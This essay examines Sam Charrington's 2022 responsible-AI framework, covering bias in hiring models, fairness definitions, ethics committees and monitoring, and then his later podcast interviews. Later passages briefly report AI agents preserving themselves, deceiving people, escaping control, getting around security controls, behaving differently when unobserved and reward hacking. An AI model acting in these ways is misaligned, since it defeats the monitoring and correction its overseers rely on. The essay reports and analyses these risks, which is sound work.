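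He then divided the risks into inherent ones, which come from how AI works, and contextual ones, which come from how people use it and the environment in which they create it. The distinction was unclear from the start. When Moehring asked him to repeat the inherent kind, he replied, "How it's created, how we make it", although he had just listed the environment in which AI is created under contextual risks. He later called opaque models and misleading patterns in data inherent risks, but he labelled no problem as purely contextual and attributed his main example to both kinds.

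These examples were all programs that predict something from past data, and two were benign. A model trained on legitimate and fraudulent card payments will reflect current fraud better than rules an analyst wrote six months ago. A factory can use sensor readings to predict when a machine is about to break. In the third example, a company trains a model on the résumés of everyone it has hired or rejected, then uses it to screen new applicants. Recruiters save time, and fewer candidates fly in for interviews, which cuts carbon emissions. "What's not to love there?" Charrington asked, then admitted that it was a trick example.

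One problem is transparency. The most powerful models use deep learning, and Charrington said even the people who build them don't really understand why they make the decisions they do. A company that turns down an applicant would at least like to know why, but it can't find out from the model. He added that researchers were making progress on this for different types of model.

A second problem is the spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what the model is supposed to recognise. Charrington imagined a set of photographs in which all the dogs are outside on grass and all the cats are indoors. A model trained on them would seem to tell the animals apart, but it would label a cat on grass as a dog because it had learned to associate grass with dogs.

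He used this to explain why "we can never really eliminate bias". In the broad sense, a bias is any pattern in the data, and machine learning works by finding such patterns. The harm comes from biases that nobody understands or is looking for. If the company's recruiters have passed applicants with traditional male names and rejected those with female or ethnic names, the model will learn that preference and apply it to new applicants.

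The cat and résumé examples show the same mechanism but need different fixes, which Charrington did not discuss. The model associates grass with the wrong animal only because of which photographs it was trained on. It will fail when tested on outdoor cats, and adding pictures of them to the training data should help. The preference for male names, however, is a real pattern in the company's records. A model that copies it will do well when tested against past decisions, and more records from the same recruiters will only reinforce it. Charrington called the model a "candidate success predictor", but it has no information about how well anyone did the job, so it can only predict whom the company would have hired. The company therefore has to look for the fault in its own hiring history as well as in the software.

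### His remedies

Charrington said that a company starting on responsible AI should first define what responsible AI means in that organisation, including what makes a system fair. This is hard because reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. If a model accepts 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, regardless of sex, it will accept 58 men and 42 women. The model meets a definition of fairness that requires treating equally qualified people alike, but not one that requires accepting the same share of each group.

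A company therefore has to choose a definition, and it makes sense to do so before building anything. But Charrington left the choice to the company. He did not discuss what part a regulator should have in it, or the rejected applicants, who might prefer another definition.

He also recommended mixed teams. He said that five or seven years earlier, companies had expected one data scientist to know everything about both the models and the business. Successful teams now included data engineers, who extract data from company systems, and machine learning engineers, who put models into real applications. Product staff turned users' needs into a problem that an algorithm could solve, and user-experience designers kept the focus on people. He offered this mainly as an observation about which teams worked best, "independent of the questions about responsible AI". Moehring added lawyers and risk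 managers to the list and pointed out that such teams often misunderstand each other. Charrington agreed, saying that two departments may not even mean the same thing by "customer", let alone by "fair".

Charrington thinks none of this works without support from the top, because otherwise the people responsible for ethics "don't have teeth". He gave Microsoft's Aether committee, which brings together researchers and senior leaders, as a good example. He described how it might handle software that can learn anyone's voice and read text aloud in it. The committee can decide that Microsoft will offer the software only to certain customers for specific uses, and it can enforce that decision because the chief executive backs it. He said that ethics teams at other companies, which he didn't name, had pushed back without that support and "the machine chewed them up".

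The Aether example is the strongest part of his advice because it includes the power to keep a product off the market. However, a committee that depends on the chief executive can restrain everyone else in the company but not the chief executive.

His last remedy was to monitor a model after release. In 2019 he told Maguire that companies were still working out how to do this. In 2022 he said that early efforts had focused on a model's accuracy, but that a model in use "needs constant care and feeding". For the hiring model, this could mean checking each month how many men and women it accepts.

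Moehring asked Charrington to name start-ups that were helping with responsible AI. He first recalled his podcast interview with the researcher Abeba Birhane, who had cautioned against "tech solutionism", the belief that technology can fix any problem. He took from it that responsible AI needs a human-centred approach and that technology isn't necessarily the answer. He then named several start-ups that sell monitoring tools, including Arthur AI, Fiddler Labs and WhyLabs, though he said the idea excited him more than any one company. The warning and the list are compatible as long as the tools only reveal a problem and people decide what to do about it. If a chart shows that a model rejects more women, for example, someone still needs the authority to switch the model off.

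### Jobs

Moehring also brought up the workers whose tasks machines would take over. Charrington said he hoped that in the long term AI would prompt people to "reevaluate the relationship between labor and livelihood" and let them spend their time on the best contribution they could make. He expected "a rocky road" before then, with a lot of retraining.

Charrington goes further here than the usual advice to retrain, because he questions whether people should have to depend on a job for their living. But he put it as a hope and did not say what would replace wages, who would pay for it or how long the rocky part might last.

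He returned to the subject that December, after the release of ChatGPT. In the notes to TWIML AI Podcast's *Will ChatGPT take my job?* (2022), he wrote that the program raised questions and fears about AI "in a more concrete and present way" than earlier systems had. To test whether it could do his job, he had one copy of ChatGPT interview another. He added commentary, gave his verdict at the end of the recording and asked listeners to judge for themselves. He was still hosting the podcast four years later.

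Shortly before that, his guest had been ChatGPT, speaking through an animated face. In the notes to TWIML AI Podcast's *Exploring Large Language Models with ChatGPT*, Charrington acknowledged that some researchers object to presenting AI as human because it misleads people about what AI is and can do. But he said he was relying on his listeners to understand that ChatGPT "isn't human" and is a mathematical model that is very good at predicting words.

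Soon afterwards, he was a guest on The Reasoning Show's *2023 Look Ahead to AI/ML*. The show notes list seven topics, including the cost of computing and how companies can get started, but none is about risk. The hosts presumably chose the topics, so they reflect what people wanted to hear from Charrington more than what worried him.

### What the framework leaves out

The 2022 framework suits the kind of model Charrington had in mind, one that a company trains on its own records and uses to make decisions about people or machines. It focuses on the data, the purpose and who has the power to say no. A manager could use it to find the fault in the hiring model without knowing any mathematics.

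It helps much less with a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, warned that AI agents could try to preserve themselves, deceive people and escape human control. He proposed building AI that seeks to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and using that AI to monitor the agents. Charrington's interview with Moehring does not cover the risk of unintended goals. It was Moehring who mentioned a "kill switch" and gave an example about self-driving cars failing to recognise pedestrians.

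The word "inherent" is broad enough to include such risks. The cat on grass is a simple example of a related problem, since in both cases training rewards one thing and the system learns another. But a classifier that has learned the wrong thing mislabels a picture, whereas an agent may act on what it has learned many times before anyone notices. Charrington's remedies suit the classifier better. Monitoring, for instance, works only if a system's observed behaviour is a good guide to the rest of its behaviour, and an agent capable of deception might act differently when it isn't observed.

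Few companies used agents of this kind in March 2022, so it was reasonable for Charrington to talk to a business audience about hiring software instead. He knew about the risks he left out, as he had covered *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on his show almost six years earlier.

### Questions on the podcast

Since then Charrington has mostly explored these risks by interviewing other people about them. In November 2023 he interviewed Bengio for the TWIML AI Podcast episode *AI Sentience, Agency and Catastrophic Risk with Yoshua Bengio*. They discussed the use of AI to manipulate people and concentrate power, what might follow if AI matched humans in enough areas, and what "agency" and "sentience" mean. In October 2024, TWIML published an interview with Arvind Narayanan of Princeton on the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably. Two weeks later, it published an interview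 with Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind on whether superintelligence is near.

Of the 50 episodes TWIML released from 30 April 2025 to 29 September 2026, about three are mainly about the safety or security of AI systems, judging by their titles and short descriptions. Several others deal with reliability or privacy.

In the TWIML AI Podcast's *RAG Risks* (2025), Sebastian Gehrmann, head of responsible AI in the office of Bloomberg's chief technology officer, explained that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can make a language model less safe, even when the documents it retrieves are harmless. This bears on Charrington's own advice, since TWIML's guide to RAG encourages companies to use the technique more widely. In September 2025, Christian Szegedy of Morph Labs argued that formal mathematics, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, could make AI safer and more robust.

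The third, TWIML AI Podcast's *Why AI Agents Break the GenAI Security Model with Devvret Rishi* (2026), comes closest to updating the 2022 remedies. Rishi, who runs the AI business of the security company Rubrik, said that agents can get around controls in surprising ways. When they work at machine speed, asking a person to approve each action can become "security theater", a show of safety that stops very little. He wanted companies to enforce rules while the agent is running and to be able to undo its actions. Rubrik sells software for this, and its name appears in 11 of the 28 links in the episode's notes. Rishi's argument may still be right, but he has a commercial interest in it.

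In all these cases, the published notes credit the claims to the guest, while Charrington "explores" and "discusses". That is normal for an interviewer, and he may have given his own opinions in the recordings. In 2017 he predicted that AI would be more important than the internet, but he is not known to have made a comparable public estimate of its dangers.

His recent questions go beyond the 2022 framework. In September 2026 he asked Greg Burnham of Epoch AI how fast AI is progressing, now that it helps solve research problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. The notes focus on how to measure progress and where models still struggle, such as learning from experience. On 3 November he spoke to Richard Socher, co-founder of Recursive, about AI that improves AI. According to TWIML, they covered reward hacking, the cleaning robot's problem from 2016, which makes it hard to tell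 real improvements from false ones. They also discussed whether commercial incentives can keep increasingly capable systems aligned, so that they act as people intend, a question in which Socher has a commercial interest.
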